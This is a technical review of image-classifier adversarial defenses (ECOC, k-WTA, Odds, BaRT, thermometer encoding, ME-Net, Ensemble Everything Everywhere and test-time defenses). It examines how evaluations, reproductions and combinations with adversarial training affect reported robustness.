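With ECOC they made the opposite choice from ADP and kept the designers' networks. ECOC here consists of four networks that together predict a 32-bit code for each image. Predicting bits is a simpler job than choosing among ten classes, so the designers had used much smaller networks than ResNet56. Mahmood and colleagues feared that four large networks would have far more parameters than the task needs. The choice respects the original design, but it makes the common baseline a poor one. If $V_{\text{small}}$ is the accuracy of similar small networks with an ordinary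 output layer, then

$$A = D - V_{\text{ResNet}} = (D - V_{\text{small}}) + (V_{\text{small}} - V_{\text{ResNet}}).$$

The first term measures the effect of the error-correcting codes, and the second measures only the difference between two network designs. Mahmood and colleagues did not train the ordinary small networks, so the two terms can't be separated.

The second term is probably negative on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence from ImageNet that deeper networks resist transferred attacks better, and suggest that ComDefend gains a little just from its added layers. By the same reasoning, ECOC's smaller networks would start at a disadvantage. ECOC scored three points below the undefended network on CIFAR-10, but its codes could still have helped slightly if the smaller networks lowered the score by more than three points.

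ECOC also trained for longer on CIFAR-10, making 400 passes through the data in batches of 200 images, while the undefended network made 200 passes. For Fashion-MNIST, the group took the designers' code for handwritten digits and changed only the dataset. The group doesn't mention checking whether the same settings suit images of clothing equally well.

k-WTA has a different kind of mismatch. Its network ran in PyTorch, while the undefended ResNet56 ran in Keras, another software library. Mahmood and colleagues blame this for k-WTA's lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 87.5% against 92.8%. The two libraries do have different default settings, and k-WTA's designers had said that their activation function costs almost no clean accuracy. Still, the new activation function might have caused the loss, as might some difference in training. An ordinary ResNet56 trained in PyTorch with the k-WTA settings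 would have shown which. If it reached only 87.5%, the software or training would be to blame, and it would also be a better baseline for $A$.

Readers cannot investigate this much further from the paper. The main text refers to a detailed explanation in the appendix, but neither the preprint nor the journal version has an appendix section on k-WTA. The appendix also omits the share of values that each layer keeps, which is the defense's most important setting.

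### A k-WTA failure in print twice

One k-WTA run appears to have failed. The Fashion-MNIST results table for an attacker with 25% of the training data lists an accuracy loss of 85.16 points for k-WTA, which would leave it with 8.4% clean accuracy, slightly worse than random guessing among ten classes.

The journal version, published about a year after the preprint, repeats the figure. The same row has other strange values, which a single misprint would not explain. Under the C&W attack and a related one called EAD, k-WTA's accuracy is 28 to 44 points lower than the undefended network's. When the attacker has half the training data, the gap is one to five points. These attacks barely affect the undefended network in either table, so k-WTA was probably failing on images that were almost unaltered.

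However, the row's results under MIM and PGD look normal. A network with 8.4% clean accuracy should not produce such a mixture, so the entries may come from different runs, at least one of which loaded the wrong weights or scaled the images incorrectly. The paper's conclusions do not depend on this row, but it shows that a failed run can remain in a paper through preprint and journal review when nobody compares the clean accuracies reported for what should be the same network.

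### Odds and its upside-down threshold

The second oddity matters more, because it concerns one of only two defenses that passed the 25-point mark on CIFAR-10. To see what is wrong, it helps to know how Odds decides whether to reject an image. Suppose that the network has given an image $x$ the label $y$, and let $f_z(x)$ be its raw score for another class $z$. Odds adds random noise $\eta$ and measures how much ground $z$ gains on $y$:

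$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big].$$

The rebuilt version does this 256 times for each image, adjusts each result for what is usual for that pair of classes, and averages the adjusted results to get $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$. It rejects the image if $\bar g_{y,z}(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,z}$ for any class $z$. The idea is that noise tends to push an adversarial example back toward its correct class. With higher thresholds, the defense rejects fewer images.

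Mahmood and colleagues set the thresholds for seven false-positive rates, a term that for a detector normally means the share of natural images it wrongly rejects. Clean accuracy should therefore fall as the rate rises. On CIFAR-10 it climbs steeply instead:

| Stated false-positive rate | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 79.6% |
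| 20% | 43.2% | 78.5% |
| 30% | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| 40% | 75.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 78.8% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 79.1% |

A detector that wrongly rejects 80% of natural images can label at most 20% of them correctly, yet the table lists an accuracy of 99.3%. That is also higher than the 92.8% accuracy of the classifier behind the detector. The journal version has the same numbers.

Mislabeled columns would explain both problems. Mahmood and colleagues calculated the thresholds from the statistics of adversarial examples, so the stated rate could be the share of adversarial examples that Odds accepts, and the "clean accuracy" the share of natural images it accepts. Looser thresholds would then raise both, as they do on CIFAR-10.

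The appendix doesn't state which setting the main comparison used, but the main results are consistent with the 40% setting. Odds has a clean accuracy of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 and 75.5% on Fashion-MNIST. If the group used the 40% setting, Odds accepted 75.2% and 78.6% of natural images and labeled about 95% and 96% of the accepted ones correctly. Those rates are plausible for classifiers with 93% and 94% accuracy, because the detector should remove some of the images they mislabel.

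If the reading is correct, the rebuilt detector performed poorly even on the adversarial examples used to set its thresholds. At the 50% setting, it would let through half of them while rejecting about 14% of natural CIFAR-10 images. A comparison with the detection rates in the original paper would have shown whether Odds itself or the rebuild was responsible. Mahmood and colleagues had the original code but do not report this comparison.

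Odds gained only 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. Changing the threshold there has almost no effect, which suggests that something in the test was not working. The small gain may come from a fault in the rebuild, so it is weak evidence that the method fails on pictures of clothing.

The low scores could also be due to the small changes in the calibration examples. Mahmood and colleagues set the thresholds using PGD with a limit of 0.005 per pixel on CIFAR-10 and 0.015 on Fashion-MNIST, because Odds was designed on the assumption that changes would be small. The attacks in the comparison were allowed changes of up to 0.05 and 0.1, respectively. Gong's detector had gone from near-perfect detection to almost none when the size of the change differed from that in training, so the mismatch could matter here too.

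Mahmood and colleagues also left out the part of Odds that can propose a corrected label when the test identifies an image as altered. They describe this step but count Odds as a defense that rejects suspicious images, so they evaluated only its detector. Their scores do not measure how often the correction would have recovered the right label.

### Tuning effort as a confounder

The group searched for good settings much more extensively for some defenses than for others. It tried 100 combinations for feature distillation, seven thresholds for Odds, and two training recipes for BaRT. For ADP and the distribution classifier, it used values from the original papers. BUZz's transformations had already been chosen for the same two datasets.

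Let $D_i^*$ be the best accuracy under attack that defense $i$ could reach with ideal settings, and let $r_i$ be the accuracy it loses because the evaluator used other settings. The measured difference between two defenses is then

$$D_1 - D_2 = (D_1^* - D_2^*) - (r_1 - r_2).$$

Comparing the methods requires only the first bracket. The second measures how well the evaluator tuned them, and it is zero only if both defenses fall equally far short of their best. Giving every defense the same number of trials would help, but it wouldn't guarantee equal shortfalls. Feature distillation received by far the largest search, but that search used the wrong attack, so its shortfall $r$ could still be larger than that of a defense whose published settings happened to fit.

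A fairer procedure would give every defense the same number of trials and score each trial on validation images rather than test images, using the attack from the main comparison. The evaluator would decide beforehand how much clean accuracy a defense could lose, to avoid choosing arbitrarily among several reasonable trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness. Mahmood and colleagues chose feature distillation's settings using the clean test set, but because that set has 10,000 images, this probably inflated the defense's clean accuracy only slightly.

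Uneven tuning is unlikely to overturn the study's largest result, BUZz-8's 35-point lead over Odds on CIFAR-10. The only direct measure of how much a rebuilding decision can matter is the difference between the two BaRT recipes, which is eight points. But many of the other defenses are within eight points of another defense, so their order is much less secure.

### A second rebuild of BaRT

The black-box comparison did not tune BaRT systematically, but Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) later did in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They tried to build the strongest defense of this type before attacking it. They chose the transformations deliberately and tuned their parameters with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next.

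Sitawarin and colleagues also re-examined the attack used in BaRT's own evaluation. Steps such as rounding have no useful gradient, so BaRT's designers had used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real transformation to the image but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Sitawarin's team found BPDA ineffective against BaRT's transformations, so the original paper probably overestimated the defense's robustness. With a better attack, they found that even their tuned version of BaRT was not robust on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

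| | Mahmood and colleagues | Sitawarin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST | Imagenette |
| Transformations | As published, with small changes | Selected for strength |
| Tuning | Two training recipes | Bayesian optimization |
| Attack | Examples made on a substitute network | New attack, replacing BPDA |
| Best result | +18.4 points on CIFAR-10, +30.6 on Fashion-MNIST, under MIM | Not robust |
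| Adversarial training | Excluded | Tested separately, with a large gain |
| Code released | Yes | Yes |

These results are compatible, because a defense can make a substitute attack less successful and still fail against an attacker who works directly on the defense. Mahmood and colleagues could have underestimated BaRT by using transformations unsuited to small images. Poor tuning is a much less convincing explanation for the failure that Sitawarin and colleagues found, because they had tried to make the defense as strong as they could. Imagenette is also closer to the pictures BaRT was designed for.

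The drawback of this approach is that Sitawarin and colleagues broke a tuned variant of BaRT, not the defense as published. But they were trying to improve on BaRT, and any advantage the original had over their version would have to come from choices that their search missed. Their result is better evidence for judging the mechanism, while that of Mahmood and colleagues better shows what happens when someone applies the published transformations to a new dataset with little adjustment.

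Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defense on adversarial examples from their new attack, which made it much more robust. The black-box study did not allow adversarial training, so it left out this version, which may be the one most worth using.

### How often a rebuild succeeds

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff, BaRT's first author, reviewed his own attempts to implement 255 machine learning papers published between 1984 and 2017. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%), without looking at the original code for any of the 255.

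He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match his results. His speedup only had to be of the same order of magnitude as the claimed one, and as a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. These standards are fairly generous for defenses, because an error of a few points could reorder several of them in the black-box comparison.

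Replies from authors made the most striking difference. Raff contacted authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers for which he got a reply and only one of the other 24. He cautions that a reply may also have made him try harder. He reproduced 46% of the 50 papers, compared with 68% of the other 205, probably because he wrote to authors mostly when he was stuck.

The designers of BaRT and the distribution classifier both replied. If each rebuild had the 85% success rate of papers with a reply, and the two were independent, the chance that both would succeed is $(22/26)^2 \approx 0.72$. Carlini and Wagner needed seven re-implementations for their detectors. Without help, and with an independent 63.5% chance of success for each, the chance that all seven would succeed is about 4%. Their actual chance was better because they discussed the defenses with some of the authors and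 checked the results.

Raff's rates are only a rough guide. He made all the attempts himself, many of them for a software library he was writing, and some of the methods were already well known, with lecture notes and other explanations available. He included no papers from 2018 or later, so none of the nine defenses could have been in the sample. Some attempts also took far longer than a comparison study could allow, and the longest successful one took four and a half years of intermittent work.

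Raff deliberately avoided using released code when he reproduced papers, and he found no significant link between its release and his success. This suggests that papers with released code do not describe their methods any more completely than papers without it. The code itself could still help someone comparing defenses. Raff succeeded more often with papers that were clearly written and stated their settings. When he failed, he usually suspected unclear notation, a missing step, or a small unstated detail that changed the results.

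Mahmood and colleagues got BaRT running because its paper included code for the transformations and its authors answered questions. They were still uncertain how to train the defense and which transformations to use on small images, because BaRT's authors had never tried it on the datasets they were using.

Raff could identify his 93 failures by comparing his results with the published ones, but most of these rebuilds had no such comparison available. BaRT and feature distillation, for example, had no published results on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, so a faulty version of either would simply have received a low score.

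## Defenses combined with adversarial training

The black-box comparison left out adversarial training to measure each defense on its own, so it can't show what a defense would add to an adversarially trained network. The two quantities can differ greatly. Suppose that four versions of a classifier keep the following robust accuracy, under equally strong attacks with the same perturbation limit:

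| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the mechanism** | 0% | 50% |
| **With the mechanism** | 20% | 52% |

Let $R_{m,t}$ be the accuracy in one of these cells, where $m=1$ means that the network has the mechanism and $t=1$ that it has adversarial training. The mechanism's contribution is then

$$R_{1,0}-R_{0,0} = 20 \text{ points} \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_{1,1}-R_{0,1} = 2 \text{ points},$$

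depending on which network it joins. Someone who can't afford adversarial training should look at the 20, and someone who already uses it should look at the two.

If a paper reports only 52% accuracy for the combination and 0% for the undefended network, readers can't tell how much the added mechanism contributes beyond adversarial training. The results would be the same if adversarial training alone reached 52% and the mechanism did nothing, or if adversarial training alone reached 60% and the mechanism lowered it.

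A mechanism that adds 20 points on its own may add only two to adversarial training because both techniques protect many of the same images. If the combination protects every image that either technique protects alone, then 18 of the mechanism's 20 points come from images that adversarial training already protects. This overlap is harmless, but a mechanism can also interfere with adversarial training, as several published defenses did.

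### Thermometer encoding

An ordinary classifier receives each color value of a pixel as one number between 0 and 1. Thermometer encoding replaces that number with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding was meant to break the classifier's nearly linear behavior, which some researchers blamed for adversarial examples.

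Ordinary gradient steps don't work on a thermometer code because its digits change in jumps. Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) therefore wrote their own attack, LS-PGA, and used it for both adversarial training and testing. Their paper, *Thermometer Encoding*, reported that the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack had risen from 50.00% to 79.16%. The 50.00% matches what Mądry and colleagues had reported for adversarial training alone, under seven steps of PGD.

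Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the result of about 80% under LS-PGA. They then attacked the same kind of network with BPDA, using a smooth ramp as the approximation of the encoding. These are the results at a limit of 0.031:

| | Original evaluation | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Adversarial training alone | 50% | 47–50% |
| Both | 79% | 30% |

The figure for adversarial training alone is a range because the study's summary table gives 47% and its text gives 50%. The encoding's contribution on top of adversarial training went from a gain of 29 points to a loss of at least 17. The original evaluation already contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, so a transferred attack was more effective than the white-box one.

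Buckman's team had compared the combination with the right baseline, and the baseline figure was about right. The error was almost entirely in the other cell. If $e_{m,t}$ is the amount by which a weak attack overstates the accuracy in a cell, the measured contribution on top of adversarial training is

$$(R_{1,1}-R_{0,1}) + (e_{1,1}-e_{0,1}).$$

PGD works well on an ordinary network, so $e_{0,1}$ is small. If the mechanism masks gradients, $e_{1,1}$ can be very large. For thermometer encoding, it was at least 49 points.

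A weak attack is a bigger problem when a defense is combined with adversarial training, because the attack is used for training as well as testing. If the attack can't find the worst allowed version of each image, the network learns to resist easier examples, and a test with the same attack then gives it a high score. Athalye's group attribute the 30% to the network having trained against LS-PGA and being unable to adapt to stronger attacks.

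The 30% and 47% networks therefore differ in both the encoding and the quality of the training attack. Separating the two effects would require training an encoded network on examples from the BPDA attack. If it reached 47%, the encoding would be useless but harmless. Athalye and colleagues report no such network, so their result is stronger evidence against the published combination than against the encoding itself.

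The choice of training examples matters a lot even without a new encoding. Cascade adversarial training, another of the nine defenses in the study, trains on iterative examples made for an earlier network and makes only one-step examples for the current one. It kept about 15% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.015, where the method of Mądry and colleagues kept over 70%.

### Code for the nine defenses, and a mistake in one rebuild

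The result for thermometer encoding comes from a re-implementation. Athalye and colleagues had complete code for four defenses: the adversarial training of Mądry's group, a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality, a set of input transformations, and random resizing and padding. They re-implemented the other five without complete code: thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning, PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and cascade adversarial training.

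Reproducing the 80% first makes a serious mistake in the encoding unlikely. The 2018 paper mentions no such check for stochastic activation pruning, and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that his re-implementation of that defense contained an error. The 2018 attack no longer worked once he had corrected it. After he adapted the attack with BPDA, accuracy fell to 0.1% at a limit of 0.031, close to the 0% originally published.

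The conclusion about the defense still stands, although the evidence published for that conclusion in 2018 was flawed. Carlini says he should have noticed the error earlier, because the rebuilt network needed a different setting from the one in the original paper. The discrepancy was found only because both groups had released their code by the time of publication.

Of the three defenses proposed in combination with adversarial training, only thermometer encoding has a figure for the combination. Athalye's group reports that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained network, but gives no figure. On an ordinary network, PixelDefend kept 9% accuracy under attack, against a claimed 46%. It only cleans up images at test time, so it can't harm the training. The group reports no results for input transformations combined with adversarial training, although the designers of that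 defense had also tried adversarially trained classifiers.

### Four combinations from the 2020 study

Tramèr and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of several of the thirteen defenses they studied. They used the designers' code or models, so faulty rebuilding probably doesn't explain the low scores. All results are for CIFAR-10, with changes limited to eight brightness levels.

**k-WTA** replaces the usual activation function. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) compared the two on networks with and without adversarial training, changing nothing else, and k-WTA performed better in every case. This full two-by-two comparison is better designed than most.

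k-WTA appeared robust because it was tested with unsuitable attacks. It makes a network's output change abruptly with tiny changes to the image, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr's group saw the loss fluctuate sharply under ordinary PGD, which found adversarial examples apparently by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. This reduced the ordinary k-WTA network's accuracy under attack from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%.

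Tramèr and colleagues don't give a score for the same adversarially trained network with its usual activation function, but elsewhere in the paper they report over 40% for adversarial training alone on a ResNet-18, the architecture they used for k-WTA. By that measure, the new activation function removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. The attack used in training presumably failed for the same reason as the one used in testing.

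Xiao's team had also tried adversarial examples transferred from another network. According to Tramèr's group, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claimed robust accuracy of about 50% or less. This matters particularly for defenses combined with adversarial training, because adversarially trained networks typically have robust accuracy in that range on CIFAR-10.

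**ME-Net** randomly discards pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest, and trains the classifier on the reconstructed images. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the published accuracies under attack of about 35% without adversarial training and 50% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 40 random choices of pixels, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The same architecture with adversarial training alone has over 40% accuracy.

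Whether ME-Net helps or hurts therefore depends on the network. It adds 15 points to an ordinary network, assuming that such a network keeps about 0% without it, but takes at least eight points away from an adversarially trained one. An evaluator who tested ME-Net only on networks without adversarial training would report a modest but real defense, and a user who then added it to an adversarially trained network would make that network less robust.

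Tramèr's group also ran a test on ME-Net that is missing for Barrage of Random Transforms. They took the classifier trained on reconstructed images, switched off the reconstruction, and attacked it directly, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Up to two thirds of the 15 points may therefore come from training on altered images, without altering them at test time. The result surprised them, and they left open whether a better attack would remove the remaining accuracy.

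A second version of ME-Net, which uses a slower reconstruction method, kept 13% accuracy without adversarial training. Its cell for the combination with adversarial training is empty. The combination was not tested because training would have taken about ten years of processor time and no trained model was available.

**Mixup Inference** blends the input with other images and averages the network's raw scores over the blends. Tramèr's group studied it only on the strongest base model its designers used, which already had a form of adversarial training and had 42.5% accuracy under attack without Mixup Inference. The designers reported 63.4% accuracy with it against an attacker unaware of the defense and about 57% against an adaptive attacker. Their adaptive attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, each produced by an attack that hadn't worked well.

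Tramèr and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole blending process at every step, and accuracy fell to 43.9%. The defense's contribution shrank from about 15 points to 1.4, and they think more steps or repetitions would have reduced it further. If the designers had compared the 57% with an undefended network at 0%, readers could not have told from the figures that most of that accuracy came from the base model.

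| Defense | Mechanism alone | Adversarial training alone | Both, as claimed | Both, under the better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 0% | 47–50% | 79% | 30% |
| k-WTA | 0% | Over 40% | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 15% | Over 40% | 50% | 32% |
| Mixup Inference | – | 42.5% | About 57% | 43.9% |

The fourth defense, **asymmetrical adversarial training**, doesn't fit into the table because adversarial training is part of its mechanism. It trains one detector per class to accept clean images of that class and reject altered images of all the others. One version gives an image the class of the highest-scoring detector, and can reject the image if every score is low.

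With the rejection threshold set to refuse 5% of natural images, that version fell from 55% robust accuracy to 37%, which is lower than standard adversarial training achieves. Tramèr's group suggest this is because the detector for the correct class never trains on altered images of that class, so it doesn't learn to keep accepting them. Removing adversarial training from this defense would leave nothing worth testing, so the only sensible comparison is with standard adversarial training.

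### When to leave adversarial training out

Excluding adversarial training is right when the designers say their mechanism works without it, because that is the claim under test. It is also reasonable when the intended users lack the resources for adversarial training. Excluding it also prevents a useless mechanism from getting a good score only because of adversarial training, as Mixup Inference would have with 43.9%.

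Testing a defense alone misleads readers who take the result as a verdict on its combination with adversarial training. ME-Net looked useful alone but did harm in combination. The opposite could happen with the noise-based detector Odds, which might add nothing to an ordinary network (the left column of the two-by-two table) but something to an adversarially trained one (the right column). Tramèr and colleagues beat Odds completely on an ordinary network by giving the altered image the same raw scores as a natural image from another class. They expect this attack would probably fail on adversarially trained networks, where matching the scores is difficult, but they left the question as an exercise for readers.

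Random transformations may be another example, since adversarial training greatly improved the version that Sitawarin and colleagues had tuned. Showing that the transformations contributed to that improvement would require a comparison with the same network trained adversarially without them.

Testing a defense only in combination with adversarial training can miss a mechanism that would help people who don't use adversarial training. An evaluator should test the defense both with and without adversarial training, unless the designers' claim rules out one of these settings. In each setting, the attack has to suit the network it is used on, in training as well as in testing.

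### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Adversarial training can also help check whether a claim is plausible. Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen defenses, had a reported accuracy under attack of 30.4% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.02 without adversarial training, higher than the 27.8% of a leading adversarially trained network. Tramèr's group considered this unlikely, and at a limit of 0.01 they reduced the defense's accuracy from 48.4% to 0%.

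Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, made a similar claim with much higher numbers. Their defense stacks four copies of an image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts, and gives the stack to one network. It also combines predictions from the network's inner layers using a procedure called CrossMax, which adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes a middle-ranked score for each class instead of the average.

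The main claim did not involve adversarial training, but a second claim did. Fort and Lakshminarayanan repeated their training on one-step adversarial examples and reported further gains. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack at eight brightness levels:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 41.4% | 46.9% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
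| Plus inner-layer predictions | 53.1% | 67.9% | 46.3% | 47.9% |
| Three such networks combined | 71.9% | 78.1% | 48.2% | 51.3% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, then scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

The table shows what adversarial training adds to the mechanism. Measuring what the mechanism adds to adversarial training would require giving the same plain network the same one-step training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead compare their results with the RobustBench leaders, which differ in both network and training.

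The samples were also small. The increase from 71.9% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 is eight more correctly classified images out of 128. In the same results, the version that scored 71.9% scored 68.75% under each of the two attacks in the suite. The 71.9% seems to come from classifying the attacked images once more, since fresh noise would let the network get some of them right the second time.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) used the official code to train the defense without adversarial training, then attacked it. They explain in a footnote that the adversarially trained models and their training code had not been released. The same was true of the larger models behind the original paper's best figures, so they started from 61.8% on CIFAR-10 instead of 71.9%. The 61.8% matched the results in the code repository.

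| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus averaging over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Much of the drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while making the adversarial examples. If CrossMax really added robustness, examples made without it should not have worked so well against the full defense. Zhang's group concludes that CrossMax masks gradients. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had tested variants of CrossMax and concluded that masking was very unlikely.

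They had also attributed about 40 points of their CIFAR-10 result to the several resolutions, 10 to the inner layers and 20 to combining three networks. These add up to about 70 points, but the released version was only 11% accurate under the stronger attack. An ablation under a weak attack can measure how well each component hides the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues sensibly tested the defense without adversarial training, because its main claim was robustness without it. The claims of 78.1% and 51.3% for the adversarially trained version remain untested. They are hard to believe, because the same attack suite overestimated the ordinary version's robustness by about 50 points. The adversarially trained version would probably keep more than 11%, since adversarial training usually provides some real robustness. But thermometer encoding and k-WTA both ended up less robust than adversarial training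 alone, and without the missing models nobody can tell whether this defense would too.

The first version of the evaluation had a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. The final perturbations could be ten times too large, which made the defense look weaker than it was. After Fort found the mistake, Zhang's group corrected it and published new results. Their revised PGD attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original data.

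### Defenses from 2025 and 2026

Complete two-by-two comparisons are hard to find in recent defense papers. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) adds its framework, PIAT, to five existing adversarial training methods. On a large network under AutoAttack, the gains were 0.57, 2.67, 3.35, 3.26 and 4.96 points. PIAT is itself a change to adversarial training, so only the adversarially trained column of the two-by-two matters. The gains varied so much between methods that a test on only one could have suggested anything from almost no effect to an improvement of about five points.

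*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. The paper reports that A3 improves on earlier plug-in modules across several adversarial training methods. Unlike PIAT, such a module could also be added to an ordinary network, and it would be useful to know its effect there. The paper's requirements for a plug-in include differentiability, to avoid masking gradients, whereas k-WTA, a similar plug-in change, was designed to mask them.

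*Trans-defense* (2025) puts a denoising network in front of the classifier and then retrains the classifier on denoised images. The paper calls this step "adversarial retraining", though it is closer to the network retraining that many defenses need. Its ablation compares the denoiser alone with the denoiser plus retraining:

| Dataset | Attack | Denoiser alone | Denoiser and retraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
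| MNIST | PGD | 89.8% | 98.4% | +8.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 78.8% | 88.6% | +9.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 74.8% | 83.3% | +8.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MIM | 68.8% | 84.0% | +15.2 |

The paper summarizes the gain as 10 to 12 points, but it ranges from 6.5 to 15.2 points across the datasets and attacks. The ablation has no row for the retrained classifier without the denoiser. The corresponding test for ME-Net suggested that retraining accounted for much of its robustness, so the denoiser's share of these scores could be much smaller than the first column implies.

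## Test-time defenses placed on adversarially trained networks

Retraining is no obstacle to a fair comparison if the defense leaves the classifier's weights alone. Test-time defenses do their work while classifying. For each incoming image, they run an optimization or a generative model that changes the image, or the network's internal activations, before the network gives its label. If $f$ is the base model and $T$ is the step that changes the image, the defended system computes $f(T(x))$ and the base model computes $f(x)$, with the same weights in both. An evaluator can switch $T$ off and calculate what it adds:

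$$\text{contribution of } T = R(f\circ T) - R(f).$$

$R$ is each system's robust accuracy under the strongest known attack on that system. When $f$ is adversarially trained, these values give the right column of the two-by-two comparison without any new training.

### Nine defenses, switched on and off

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, made this comparison for nine defenses. Seven change the image and two change the network:

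- AID-purifier shifts the image until a second network considers it less likely to be adversarial.
- HD shifts the image to increase the loss summed over all classes, on the theory that wrong labels give way more easily than correct ones.
- SODEF passes the network's features through a layer defined by a differential equation, whose solution should settle at a stable point.
- Contrastive purification shifts the image until the network's features for several distorted copies of it agree.
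- The anti-adversary defense shifts the image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it would have given anyway.
- SOAP shifts the image until the classifier gives two distorted copies of it similar outputs.
- ATLD+ takes one step toward what a second network recognizes as a clean image.
- Closed-loop control adds corrections to the activations of each layer.
- ADP adds noise to the image, removes it with a generative model, and averages the classifier's answers over ten such runs.

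Croce and colleagues used the designers' code for seven of the defenses. HD had no official code, so they implemented the defense from its paper. Under the original kind of attack, their version kept 69.2% accuracy, which they describe as in line with the published result for the same classifier. For ADP, they name the sources of the two networks but not the source of the code that joins them.

Closed-loop control was the hardest defense to reproduce, even with released code. Some settings in the code differed from those in the paper, others appeared in neither, and the release did not include a trained network. The best configuration that Croce and colleagues found had 34.5% accuracy under the original attack, while the designers had reported 50%. The study's summary table lists 34.5% as the reported figure, but the table below uses the designers' 50%.

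The results are for CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to eight brightness levels, or two for closed-loop control. The time to classify an image is given relative to the base model.

| Defense | Base model | Cost | Claimed | Base alone | Defended | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AID-purifier | Adversarially trained | 40× | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | −5.5 |
| HD | Adversarially trained | 46× | 65.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | −2.0 |
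| SODEF | Adversarially trained | 2× | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | −1.7 |
| Contrastive purification | Adversarially trained | 407× | 63.8% | 59.4% | 58.4% | −1.0 |
| Anti-adversary | Adversarially trained | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 0.0 |
| SOAP | Not robust | 518× | 51.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| ATLD+ | Adversarially trained, but not robust | 4× | 65.1% | 7.7% | 12.6% | +4.9 |
| Closed-loop control | Ordinary training | 59× | 50% | 0.0% | 5.6% | +5.6 |
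| ADP | Ordinary training | 176× | 69.7% | 0.0% | 33.7% | +33.7 |

None of the five defenses with a robust base model improved on that model. The anti-adversary defense added nothing, and the other four scored lower than their base models. The loss is clearest for AID-purifier, which also lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 23.3% to 18.2%. HD's two-point drop is only 20 images out of 1,000, and on two other base models it changed accuracy by 0.0 and +0.2 points, so it is safer to conclude that HD doesn't help than that it does harm.

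The small loss in robustness from SODEF is better supported, because a second group found a larger one. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients directly through SODEF's differential equation and measured 49.3% robust accuracy, compared with 53.7% for the base model. Croce and colleagues had only used attacks generated on the base model.

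The result for contrastive purification is less certain because the defense compares each image with others in the same batch, and Croce and colleagues had to cut the batch from 512 images to 50 to fit it on one processor. However, they first reproduced the published results at the smaller size, getting 63.9% compared with the designers' 63.8%.

The four defenses that improved on their base models all started from networks with little or no robustness. Only ADP gained much, and Lee and Kim independently measured almost the same accuracy for it, 33.5%. ADP does improve an ordinary network, but its accuracy is far below the 63.0% that HD's base model achieves without a test-time defense.

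Turning a defense on and off isolates its effect better for some of these defenses than for others. SODEF replaces the base model's last layer with new layers, so the defended and undefended models don't share all their weights. SOAP and ATLD+ train the classifier together with the part that later repairs the image. Switching off the repair still leaves a network trained for the defense, so an ordinary adversarially trained network would be a useful extra baseline.

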